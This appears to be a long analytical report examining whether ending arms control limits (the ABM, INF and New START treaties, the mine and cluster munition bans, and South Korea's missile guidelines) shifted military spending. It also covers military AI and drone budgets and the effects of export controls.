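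By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to use against intercontinental missiles, fewer than half of the 100 that the ABM Treaty had allowed at one site. The treaty had ruled out their location and their purpose, which was to defend the whole country. The Missile Defense Agency's funding peaked in 2007, and CSIS's *MDA and the Color of Money* describes how the growth that officials kept forecasting never arrived. The agency requested much more for fiscal year 2026, $13.2 billion, of which $3 billion depended on a separate bill (Military Times, 2025), but this increase came more than twenty years after the withdrawal from the treaty and has little to do with it.

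American and Russian offensive forces shrank after the treaty ended, which fits Scoville's argument that it had diverted money into offensive missiles. In May 2002 Bush and Putin agreed to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. But both countries had been cutting their forces since the end of the Cold War, so the treaty's end doesn't explain the decline.

Russia invested in weapons that could get past American defences, including Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres at very high speed after a missile releases it, and two nuclear-powered weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. The military analyst Michael Kofman (2026) writes in *Running to Stand Still* that Russia has spent billions on this hedge against defences that the United States has not yet developed. When Putin unveiled the weapons in 2018, he blamed the American withdrawal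 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet engineers had started work on gliders in the 1980s, in response to President Reagan's missile-defence programme, so the withdrawal probably sped up an old idea in Avangard's case. Even so, ending a limit can steer investment into new kinds of weapon, as imposing one can.

### Missiles on trucks, ships and aircraft

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by 1991. The treaty still allowed them to launch missiles of the same range from ships, submarines and aircraft.

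The United States scrapped the ground-launched version of its Tomahawk cruise missile and kept the naval one. The Navy had planned to buy about 4,000 Tomahawks before the treaty, so the treaty didn't create the naval programme. It did keep the Army from deploying ground-launched missiles of this kind for 32 years. After the Cold War, the Navy converted four surplus ballistic missile submarines to carry up to 154 Tomahawks each.

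Russia's ship-launched missiles are a stronger sign of displacement. In October 2015 four Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria, about 1,500 kilometres away. Three of them were corvettes of under 1,000 tons, small enough to use Russia's rivers and canals, and each could carry eight missiles. A launcher on a river does much the same job as a launcher on a truck but costs far more. Russia had other uses for small warships, but the INF Treaty gave it an obvious reason to arm them with long-range missiles, because it banned ground-launched missiles of this range but not sea-launched ones.

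Russia still wanted truck-launched missiles. According to Edelman's CSBA paper, its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, complained about the INF Treaty to his American counterpart in 2005. In 2007 he told that counterpart's successor that Russia wanted ground-launched missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments proposed opening the treaty to all countries, but no others would join. Around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop missiles with the forbidden ranges. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested one, the 9M729, and Russia denied it. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 debris in Ukraine confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 there. Russia paid for missile corvettes and also broke the treaty to get truck-launched missiles, so it can't have thought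 the ships were an adequate replacement.

The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched Tomahawk 16 days later. In April 2024 the Army sent a battery of truck-drawn launchers for Tomahawks and other missiles to the Philippines. Before the withdrawal, the Army had also designed a new ballistic missile, the Precision Strike Missile, for a range of 499 kilometres, just under the banned range. The treaty's limit shaped that design, as earlier treaty limits had shaped the 10,000-ton cruisers of the 1920s. After the withdrawal the Army dropped the 499-kilometre ceiling, and it plans to buy nearly 4,000 of the missiles.

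But the Army had made long-range missiles its top priority for new equipment in 2017, when the treaty was still in force, and its main reason was China. China, which never joined the treaty, had built a large force of ground-launched missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of them would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. China put its missiles on trucks, while the treaty's members used ships and aircraft. Geography explains some of the difference, since China can reach Taiwan and Japan from its own territory and the United States has to cross an ocean.

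Sea-launched missiles have not declined since 2019. The US Navy plans 19 Virginia-class submarines with an extra section for missiles (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy is reclassifying 19 Virginia-class submarines to reflect increased attack capabilities*). The section adds room for 28 Tomahawks. The Navy designed it before the INF Treaty ended, partly to replace the four converted submarines as they retire. The United States is also developing a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Factories and ship designs probably account for some of this, and rivalry with China for more.

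Russia has so far built few ballistic missiles in the range that the INF Treaty once banned. It first used the Oreshnik, a missile in that range, in November 2024 and had built only three or four by February 2026, according to Kofman. He expects Russia to build fewer intercontinental missiles if it builds more Oreshniks, because the same plant makes both. Production of the Iskander-M, a ballistic missile with an official range of under 500 kilometres, has grown far more. Russia made about 72 a year before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and now makes 500 to 600. The INF Treaty never limited the Iskander-M, so the war is the likely cause of the increase.

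### New START and the weapons outside it

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It took effect on 5 February 2011, with the limits to be met by 2018. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, and left out stored warheads and all shorter-range nuclear weapons. Its definitions also didn't cover Russia's intercontinental-range Poseidon torpedo or Burevestnik ground-launched cruise missile. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle did count, because it is launched on a ballistic missile.

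Missile defence explains those two weapons better than an attempt to design around the treaty does. A torpedo avoids American interceptors altogether, and a low-flying cruise missile avoids those built to hit ballistic missiles in space. Russia also had only 540 deployed missiles and bombers in September 2022, so it could have added 160 without breaking the treaty. It had 1,549 of the permitted 1,550 warheads, but Poseidon would do little to get around that limit. Each submarine can carry up to six Poseidons, and Kristensen and colleagues expect three or four such submarines, which makes two dozen warheads at most.

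New START's largest gap was that it didn't limit shorter-range nuclear weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said in 2026 that Russia had "modernized and expanded" these forces while the treaty covered most deployed American warheads. Kristensen and colleagues find that Russia has more launchers, most of which can also fire conventional missiles, but not more warheads. They estimate about 1,800 warheads, down from nearly 2,000 fifteen years earlier. In 2020 American commanders predicted a large increase, which hasn't happened. The estimates are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that New START pushed Russia to shift warheads into shorter-range weapons.

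In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States hadn't replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and later rejected the offer. Russia indicated that it would stay within the limits for the time being. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

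The quickest way to exceed the old limits is to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and up to 400 more to its land-based missiles over several years. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Ten months after the limits expired, there is little sign that either country has started adding warheads on a large scale.

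Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, warned the Senate two days before New START expired that Russia could sprint ahead in such a race (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Kofman thinks a sprint is unlikely and would matter less than people fear, because extra warheads don't give the United States any more launchers to target. Adding launchers would be slow, since a Russian missile submarine takes seven or eight years to build and the war in Ukraine takes priority for funding. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the new land-based missiles are also late, the American Sentinel by at least four years and the Russian Sarmat by more than eight. Until factories can make these weapons, governments can't move much money back to them.

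One small American expenditure is a direct response to the end of New START. To comply with the treaty, the Navy had closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. In July 2025 Congress voted $62 million to reopen them after 1 March 2026. In October 2026 Andrea Howard, a naval officer, still counted 20 working tubes on each submarine (*Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, 2026). For comparison, in July 2026 the Navy awarded $76.6 billion for five new ballistic missile submarines and nine Virginia-class submarines (Ceder, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*, 2026).

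That contract is part of a programme planned under the treaty. The Navy intends to replace 14 submarines with 12 of the new Columbia class, which have 16 tubes each. This will cut the number of working tubes by almost a third, from 280 to 192, although no limit now requires it. The Navy chose 16 tubes largely to save money, and could do so partly because it expected the treaty's limits to continue. Howard points out that the hull fixes the number of tubes for the class's planned fifty years of service.

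New START may also have diverted little investment that could return when its limits ended. The Russian International Affairs Council describes the treaty's ceilings as a comfortable level at which both sides could stay for some time. The Federation of American Scientists expects mistrust to increase spending on weapons the treaty never covered, including shorter-range nuclear weapons and missile defences. That would be the opposite of what the displacement test predicts and would resemble the example in which the threat grows as the cap ends.

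### Leaving the mine and cluster munition treaties

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia and cited the threat from Russia when leaving.

Some military spending has returned to mines. A Lithuanian deputy defence minister said in 2025 that the country would spend hundreds of millions of euros on them. In December 2025 Poland announced that it would make antipersonnel mines for the first time since the Cold War, and the state-owned manufacturer Belma hoped to raise its output of all mines from about 100,000 a year to 1.2 million. Both plans include anti-vehicle mines, so only part of the spending and output would go to antipersonnel mines, the kind that had been banned. Lithuania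 had never owned cluster munitions and had no old programme to revive.

There is no sign that any of the five states cut its drone spending to pay for antipersonnel mines. Poland agreed to buy about 10,000 Warmate attack drones in May 2025, after announcing that it would leave the treaty. Military budgets were growing so fast that governments didn't have to choose between mines and drones. Lithuania planned to spend 5.38 per cent of its national output on defence in 2026, and Poland 4.8 per cent. Antipersonnel mines are also cheap. At €50 each, a million would cost €50 million, too little to make much difference to a drone budget.

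Drones may not be a substitute for mines. Both sides in Ukraine use drones to drop mines, so the two are at least partly complements. The timing also gives little reason to think the ban pushed these countries towards drones. All five had joined it by 2012, but they bought few attack drones until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Finland's €200 million of mine replacements is a more likely example of the ban redirecting spending, and Finland hasn't announced that it will give those replacements up.

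### South Korea's missile guidelines

South Korea's case is unusual because its limits ended in several steps. In 1979 it promised to limit its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a warhead of 500 kilograms in return for missile technology from the United States. These guidelines were a bargain between allies rather than a treaty with North Korea, which accepted no limit in exchange. The two governments eased the guidelines four times and ended them in May 2021.

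| Revision | Limit on ballistic missiles | Missile that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 300 km, 500 kg | Hyunmoo-2A, 300 km |
| 2012 | 800 km, 500 kg | Hyunmoo-2C, 800 km, tested in 2017 |
| 2017 | 800 km, any weight | Hyunmoo-4, 800 km, 2,000 kg |
| 2021 | None | Hyunmoo-5, with a warhead of about 8 tonnes, shown in 2024 |

The table leaves out a 2020 revision, which concerned rockets for launching satellites. Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* dates the first revision to 1997, but most accounts give 2001.

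The guidelines restricted cruise missiles much less than ballistic missiles. The Nautilus Institute notes that South Korea developed a cruise missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres while its ballistic missiles were limited to 300. This is what displacement would look like, but South Korea may have wanted the range for other reasons, since 1,500 kilometres is far more than it needs to hit any target in the North. Cruise missiles were also only a partial replacement. The Strategist's *South Korea’s impressive force of cruise and ballistic missiles* explains that they are usually more accurate, but ballistic missiles can carry much heavier warheads, are harder to shoot down and strike fast enough to penetrate earth and concrete. That penetration matters because North Korea keeps many of its weapons and command posts underground.

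After each revision of the guidelines, South Korea built a ballistic missile whose range matched the new limit. This is strong evidence that the guidelines had been holding it back. The growing threat from North Korea explains the timing of the revisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) links the 2012 change to two attacks in 2010, when North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled an island, and the 2017 change to rapid progress in the North's missiles. But the guidelines, unlike the growing threat, can explain why the designs stopped at exactly 300 and then 800 kilometres.

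The evidence on cruise missiles, the substitute, is weaker. South Korea kept them, and The Strategist mentions another model reportedly in development. Their known maximum range has stayed at about 1,500 kilometres while the ballistic missiles have grown much larger, so new investment may have shifted towards ballistic missiles. South Korea doesn't publish spending on each type in enough detail to tell.

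### The five cases compared

States resumed spending on formerly limited weapons fastest where engineers had a missile ready or nearly ready, as with the Tomahawk and the South Korean ballistic missiles. Strategic warheads were the only substitutes that fell in number, and the end of the ABM Treaty didn't cause that decline, which came after 2002.

| Limit and year it ended | Did money return? | Did the substitute shrink? | What else changed at the time? |
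|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Yes, though the rise began earlier | Yes, but for other reasons | North Korean missiles, the September 11 attacks |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | Yes, quickly in the United States | No | China's missile force, then the war in Ukraine |
| New START, 2026 | Very little so far | No sign of it yet | China's nuclear build-up, the war in Ukraine, late programmes |
| Mine and cluster munition treaties, 2025–26 | Yes, for mines, in fairly small sums | No, drone purchases continued | The war in Ukraine, fast-growing budgets |
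| South Korean guidelines, 2001–21 | Yes, after most steps | No, though its range stopped growing | North Korean attacks, nuclear tests and missiles |

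## Spending on military AI and autonomous weapons

Hardly any arms control treaty limits drones or military AI, so they are an obvious place to invest when a treaty limits something else. Spending on both has grown very quickly since 2022. The best public figures are for the United States, although some of the largest are budget requests that Congress hasn't approved.

### American requests and what Congress has agreed to

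In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for about $75 billion for drones, autonomy and defences against drones in fiscal year 2027. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) divides this into $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and their logistics, and $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and aircraft that fly alongside piloted fighters. The year before, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone systems. The $53.6 billion alone would exceed the whole defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* (2026).

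Most of the money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office set up in 2025. It received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026 and would get up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Part of the increase is spending moved from other budgets. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request consolidates all unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance, which the armed services had previously paid for separately.

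The Congressional Research Service reports that all but $1 billion of the group's request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Reconciliation would also fund the whole $29.5 billion request for the "AI Arsenal", which FedScoop describes as a plan for secure data centres and shared supercomputers. As of August 2026, no spending bill in Congress included any reconciliation money, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026).

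The annual bills offer much less. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for the group and $1.4 billion for a counter-drone task force. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Defense, 2027*, includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, of which an extra $3 billion is for the group. Neither bill is law yet. Congress has only extended 2026 funding levels until 11 December, and Hadley (2026), in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, thinks Congress is unlikely to approve the full request. Even the House's $1 billion would be more than four times what the group received in 2026.

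In July 2025, Congress enacted a reconciliation law that gave defence $156.2 billion to commit by the end of fiscal year 2029 (Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*). That money covers ships, missiles and much else besides AI and autonomous weapons. Nearly a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, so even an enacted sum can be a poor guide to what a military has bought.

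The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service would set up a matching command (Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets a target for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time.

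### Estimates for other countries

China announced a military budget of 1.78 trillion yuan (about $250 billion) for 2025 but gave no separate figure for AI. The best-known estimate of its military AI spending comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 public procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. An earlier study from the same centre estimated that Chinese military spending on AI research in 2018 was between $300 million and $2.7 billion. Both estimates are old and exclude secret contracts. Current spending is probably much higher, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say by how much.

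Russia keeps a large part of its military budget secret, so drone counts are more informative than spending figures. Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Ukraine discloses more, and in March 2025 its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year for roughly $2.5 billion, or about $550 each.

France's military spending law for 2024 to 2030 sets aside €5 billion for drones, and Britain's government has promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament.

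| | Best available figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $13.4 billion | Request for autonomous and remotely operated systems, fiscal year 2026 |
| China | More than $1.6 billion a year | Estimated AI equipment contracts, 2020 |
| Russia | More than 1.5 million drones | Official claim for 2024, mostly small drones |
| Ukraine | About $2.5 billion | Planned purchases of small attack drones, 2025 |
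| France | €5 billion over seven years | Drones of all kinds |
| Britain | More than £4 billion over about five years | Autonomous systems, mostly drones |

These figures can't be used to rank governments, because each one counts different things. Even the American total of $13.4 billion is hard to check because it is spread over 348 budget lines, as Sherman (2025) found in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*. The FY-27 request classifies much of the money as research, although some of it will buy drones for troops. An official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon doesn't want to place large orders for one model because the designs change within weeks.

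AI is also usually a component of something else. If a drone costs $500 and a module that lets it follow a target by itself costs another $100, a budget office could record $600, $100 or nothing as AI spending. Only $1.2 billion of the $13.4 billion was for the software and other technology that autonomous systems share, while $9.4 billion was for aircraft, many of them remotely piloted (DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*). Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent, of the roughly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024 had AI functions. Most drone spending is therefore still not for autonomous weapons, and equating the two would greatly overstate any shift into AI.

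Civilian companies pay for most AI research. A military that rents a commercial model benefits from billions of dollars in research spending that never appear in its budget. If a treaty led an army to rely more on AI, the army might get much more AI for very little extra money, and most of the change would not show up in a study of military budgets.

### When the spending grew

The United States was funding military AI long before the current boom. In 1983 its defence research agency, DARPA, launched a programme to develop technologies including a driverless vehicle and a computer assistant for pilots, and planned to spend about $600 million on it over five years. The ABM Treaty was in force and both superpowers were mostly observing the SALT limits, but DARPA's stated reasons for the programme were the increasing speed of battle and competition from Japan's computer industry. The programme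 produced useful research but no significant autonomous weapons. If the treaties created any demand for military AI, the technology was not yet advanced enough to meet it.

In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone video. In August 2023, it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones. Its June 2025 budget request was the first to give autonomy its own section, and it made the much larger request in April 2026. Over the same period, arms control limits were disappearing. The INF Treaty ended in 2019. Russia left the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe in November 2023, and the United States and its allies then suspended it. New START expired in February 2026.

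Spending on military AI and autonomous weapons has grown fastest as the number of arms control limits in force has fallen. If treaties pushed investment into unregulated technologies, spending should have grown while treaties still prevented states from buying what they wanted. The timing is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because the same rivalries ended the treaties and raised military budgets. A treaty could also have started a programme that became expensive only after the treaty ended. But anyone arguing this would need to identify the programme, and the American drone programmes that are now growing mostly began after 2022.

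The end of New START can't explain the April request either. The treaty ended only ten weeks earlier, too late to influence most of a budget that large, and removing a limit on missiles should, if anything, make substitutes for missiles less attractive.

### The reasons governments give

American officials explain the 2027 request mainly by pointing to the effect of drones in recent wars. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the budget, cited Ukraine's ability to fight with drones "at cost and scale". According to a Pentagon budget document quoted by GovCIO Media, the money would arm combat units with drones and protect them from the cheap ones that other states and armed groups now have. The new command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that each American weapon should cost less than the target it destroys or than what an enemy spends to stop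 it. Hegseth named the project that will create the command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows defeated armoured French knights.

China is the other main reason for this spending. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that Replicator's drones were intended particularly for the Pacific. When Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, she said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* begins its case for a larger budget with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and adds that the American military has been slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields.

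Hicks's reason comes closest to a treaty effect, because the INF Treaty had kept the United States from matching China's ground-launched missiles. But she made the announcement four years after the United States left the treaty. By then the Army could legally buy as many of these missiles as Congress would fund, yet the Pentagon also wanted cheap drones.

Ukraine's reasons are more immediate. It has too few soldiers, and Bondar describes its long-term aim as taking people out of direct combat. Jamming is the main reason for adding AI to small drones. An operator normally steers the drone by radio, and a jammer near the target can cut the connection in the last few hundred metres. A drone that can lock on to the target can finish the attack without the connection. China's 2019 defence white paper gives a vaguer reason, that war is changing and "intelligent warfare" is on the horizon.

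None of these reasons is a treaty limit. That omission proves little if a government is hiding its motives, and the Chinese and Russian documents that would settle the question are secret. But American officials have named treaties when they mattered. They justified their supercomputers as a replacement for nuclear tests, and the National Research Council's committee said it existed because of the Ottawa Convention. If a limit on missiles or mines were behind the $54 billion drone request, Pentagon officials would probably have cited it.

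### Countries inside and outside the treaties

China and Israel have pursued military AI and autonomous weapons even though neither needed them to get around a treaty limit. China, the most useful comparison, never joined the INF Treaty, New START, the European conventional forces treaty, or the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. It can build as many missiles as it likes, and has been doing so, yet it has made military AI a priority. Israel stayed outside the same agreements and in the 1990s began selling the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it without further orders.

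France belongs to both the landmine and cluster munition bans, and the United States belongs to neither. If those bans pushed armies towards drones, one might expect France to spend a larger share of its defence budget on them than the United States does. France's €5 billion is about 1.2 per cent of its planned defence spending of €413 billion between 2024 and 2030. The $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for 2026 was about 1.4 per cent of its budget. The categories don't match exactly, and the two countries have different enemies and arms industries. But these figures don't show the gap that a strong treaty effect would produce, and if Congress approved even a fraction of the 2027 request, the US share would be far larger than France's.

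Ukraine and Russia probably spend a larger share of their budgets on drones than any other country. Only Ukraine joined the landmine ban, but both are fighting the same war, and each copies the other's successful designs within months. This copying makes it harder to compare treaty members with non-members, though less so than usual here, because non-members were among the first to buy drones.

### A cap on Ukraine's army

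A treaty that limits troop numbers seems the most likely kind to increase spending on autonomous weapons, because an army that can't add soldiers has an obvious reason to buy machines that need fewer of them. Negotiators have discussed such a limit for Ukraine since spring 2022, when Russia wanted a cap of 85,000 troops and Ukraine offered 250,000. An American peace plan in November 2025 proposed 600,000. European governments responded with 800,000 in peacetime, and the draft that President Zelensky published that December used the same figure. Talks on that draft continued into 2026.

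These proposals haven't caused any documented investment in drones or AI. Ukraine started its "Army of Drones" programme in 2022 and made drone units a separate branch of its forces in 2024, before the American plan existed. Its army is short of soldiers because too few people are willing or able to serve, not because of a treaty. Officials might have expected a cap and bought drones in advance, but they already had strong reasons to buy them for the war.

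A cap of 800,000 might not restrict Ukraine even if it became law. Zelensky put the army at 880,000 in January 2025, so that cap would cut it by about 9 per cent, and a cap of 600,000 would cut it by about a third. After a ceasefire, Ukraine would want to send many of those people home and would struggle to pay the rest. It had roughly 200,000 active troops before the invasion. A cap of 85,000 would almost certainly restrict Ukraine, which would want a larger army than that with Russia next door.

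A tight cap on personnel would also affect different types of drones differently. Small, remotely piloted attack drones are partly a complement to soldiers, because they need people to fly, carry, and repair them, often several per team. An army limited to 85,000 might therefore buy fewer of them and more drones that one person could launch in large numbers and then leave alone. If any treaty creates demand for autonomous weapons in the strict sense, it could well be one that severely limits personnel.

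The 1990 treaty on German unification limits Germany's forces to 370,000 personnel. Germany now has about half that number, is short of volunteers, and hopes to reach 260,000 in the 2030s, so the cap can't be why it is buying attack drones.

### Other candidates for a treaty effect

The landmine ban is the best-documented case of an arms control treaty shifting military investment into unregulated technology. The Pentagon's work on alternatives to mines, such as the self-healing minefield, did move money into autonomous functions, but it cost only about $53 million a year. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request for autonomous systems, $13.4 billion, is about 250 times as large, before adjusting for inflation.

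Two other cases explain even less of the spending boom. The cluster munition treaty's exemption for sensor-fuzed weapons led to few sales, and the nuclear weapons laboratories would probably be using commercial AI even if they were still testing warheads.

The INF Treaty may have held back long-range one-way attack drones, which explode when they reach their target. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on wings for most of its flight. Russia used to complain that American armed drones fitted this definition, and the United States replied that, unlike missiles, its drones came back. That argument wouldn't work for the one-way drones that Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities since 2022, many of which fly over 1,000 kilometres from a truck or a ramp. In December 2025, the United States sent a squadron of similar drones to the Middle East. Their reported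 range is above the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold.

On a plain reading, both would have broken the treaty, so part of today's drone spending goes to weapons of a kind it used to control. That spending came after the limit ended, which is the opposite of a treaty pushing money into weapons it doesn't cover. But the war and the low price of drones explain most of the timing, since Russia had already shown with the 9M729 that it would break the treaty for a missile it wanted.

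### When AI replaces a weapon and when it improves one

AI can make small drones a better substitute for artillery. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited large guns, along with tanks, other armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, but not small drones. In the winter of 2023–24, when Ukraine was short of shells, its troops used small attack drones for much of the work that guns would otherwise have done. Bondar reports that automatic guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At $550 a drone, this cuts the cost of a hit from $2,750–$5,500 to less than $800, plus the price of the guidance modules.

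Decision-support software makes an army's weapons more useful and has little value without them. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used one such system, Maven, in its exercises to find targets and pass them to artillery. According to a 2024 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe probably didn't shift money into attack drones or targeting software, because its ceilings were far too high. Germany, for example, could have kept over 4,000 tanks and had about 300. A tighter limit on guns would give armies a reason to buy more attack drones, but its effect on targeting software is harder to predict. The software is less useful when there are fewer guns to direct, but a government that can't add guns also has more reason to get the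 most out of each one, just as navies modernised their old battleships after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

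## What export controls on weapons, drones and AI chips show

A country can also lose access to a weapon because a foreign supplier refuses to sell it. Like a treaty limit, a refusal leaves a military with money and a need but without the weapon it wanted. However, the buyer hasn't agreed to go without, and its rival gives up nothing in return, so the buyer faces the same threat as before. In the two-weapon example, a rival's matching cut reduced that threat. Refusal should therefore lead to more spending on substitutes than an agreed limit of the same size.

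Export controls differ from treaties in other ways too. A treaty usually forbids its members to make more of the weapon, but a buyer refused an export can build it at home or buy it from someone else. The money may then stay in the same class of weapon, which isn't displacement as defined here. Refused buyers also tend to lack know-how, which is often why they were importing, whereas many states that sign treaties have built the weapon for years. Export controls are therefore better evidence of how hard states look for substitutes than of how good a treaty member's substitutes would be.

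### Australia's radar warning receiver

The United States denied Australia some of the electronic equipment that protects fighter aircraft from radar-guided missiles, and Australia spent many years developing its own (Hall and Wylie, 2010, *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*). One product was the ALR-2002, a receiver that warns pilots of enemy radar. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *ALR-2002 Radar Warning Receiver*, government scientists and a local company began work in 1992 and produced a demonstration model in 15 months for about A$5 million, although Australian industry had never designed and built such a complex receiver before.

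Turning the demonstration model into a working product was much harder. The government made BAE Systems Australia its preferred supplier for the air force's F/A-18 fighters and approved the receiver for two types of army helicopter, FlightGlobal reported. But engineers had trouble integrating the receiver with the F/A-18, and the government later chose an American one because the Australian one would miss its deadlines. By then Australia had reportedly spent almost A$100 million on it (FlightGlobal). In September 2009 the government also stopped work on the version for Black Hawk helicopters (Defense Industry Daily's *Project Failure*). Hall and Wylie say Australian research on this kind of equipment for fast jets ended the same year.

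The dates cast some doubt on whether Australia dropped its substitute because the United States granted access. Australia had asked to buy 73 of the American receivers by August 2000 (Cole, 2000), years before it gave up on its own receiver for the F/A-18. If the United States was already willing to sell, the Australian project continued after the denial had ended, and Australia dropped it because it was late.

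Hall and Wylie do not establish cause and effect. They warn governments against committing large budgets to home-made substitutes, but add that such projects may put pressure on a supplier to relent. If that happened here, Australia's receiver served as a bargaining chip that Australia, unlike the Pentagon with its cruise missile, was willing to give up.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among supplier countries, dating from 1987. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports in the strictest category, which covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, falls in this category.

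The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American think tank that promotes air power, argued that the restrictions were driving American partners to buy from China. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, complained in a letter to Elon Musk in January 2025 that American bureaucracy had let China, Turkey and Israel overtake the company (DefenseMirror's *China, Turkey, Israel Getting Ahead in Drone Sales* (2025)). The claim is partly right, though General Atomics had an obvious interest in blaming the rules.

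The best evidence for this comes from the Middle East. According to SDQuebec, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates asked for American drones, were refused, and bought comparable ones from China. China doesn't belong to the regime. All three countries had asked Washington first, so they would probably have bought at least some American drones if they could have. But the Obama administration's 2015 export policy also imposed conditions, such as assurances about how buyers would use the drones (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales*). The United States sold Reapers to Britain and Italy under the same international rule, so American doubts about particular buyers mattered as well.

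The limits explain much less of Turkey's success. Its most popular armed drone, the TB2, costs around $5 million, compared with an estimated $20 million for a Reaper, so buyers can better afford to risk losing it, according to Crisis Group. Turkey has belonged to the regime since 1997, but it could export the TB2 because the drone is lighter and has a shorter range than the Reaper and falls under a looser standard, as Daily Sabah notes. American companies could have sold a drone of that size under the same standard, but they had concentrated on larger, more expensive ones.

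Turkey had tried to buy armed drones from the United States, but Congress was unwilling, which may have encouraged Turkey to develop its own. Turkey was also trying to build up its arms industry generally, so it might well have developed them anyway.

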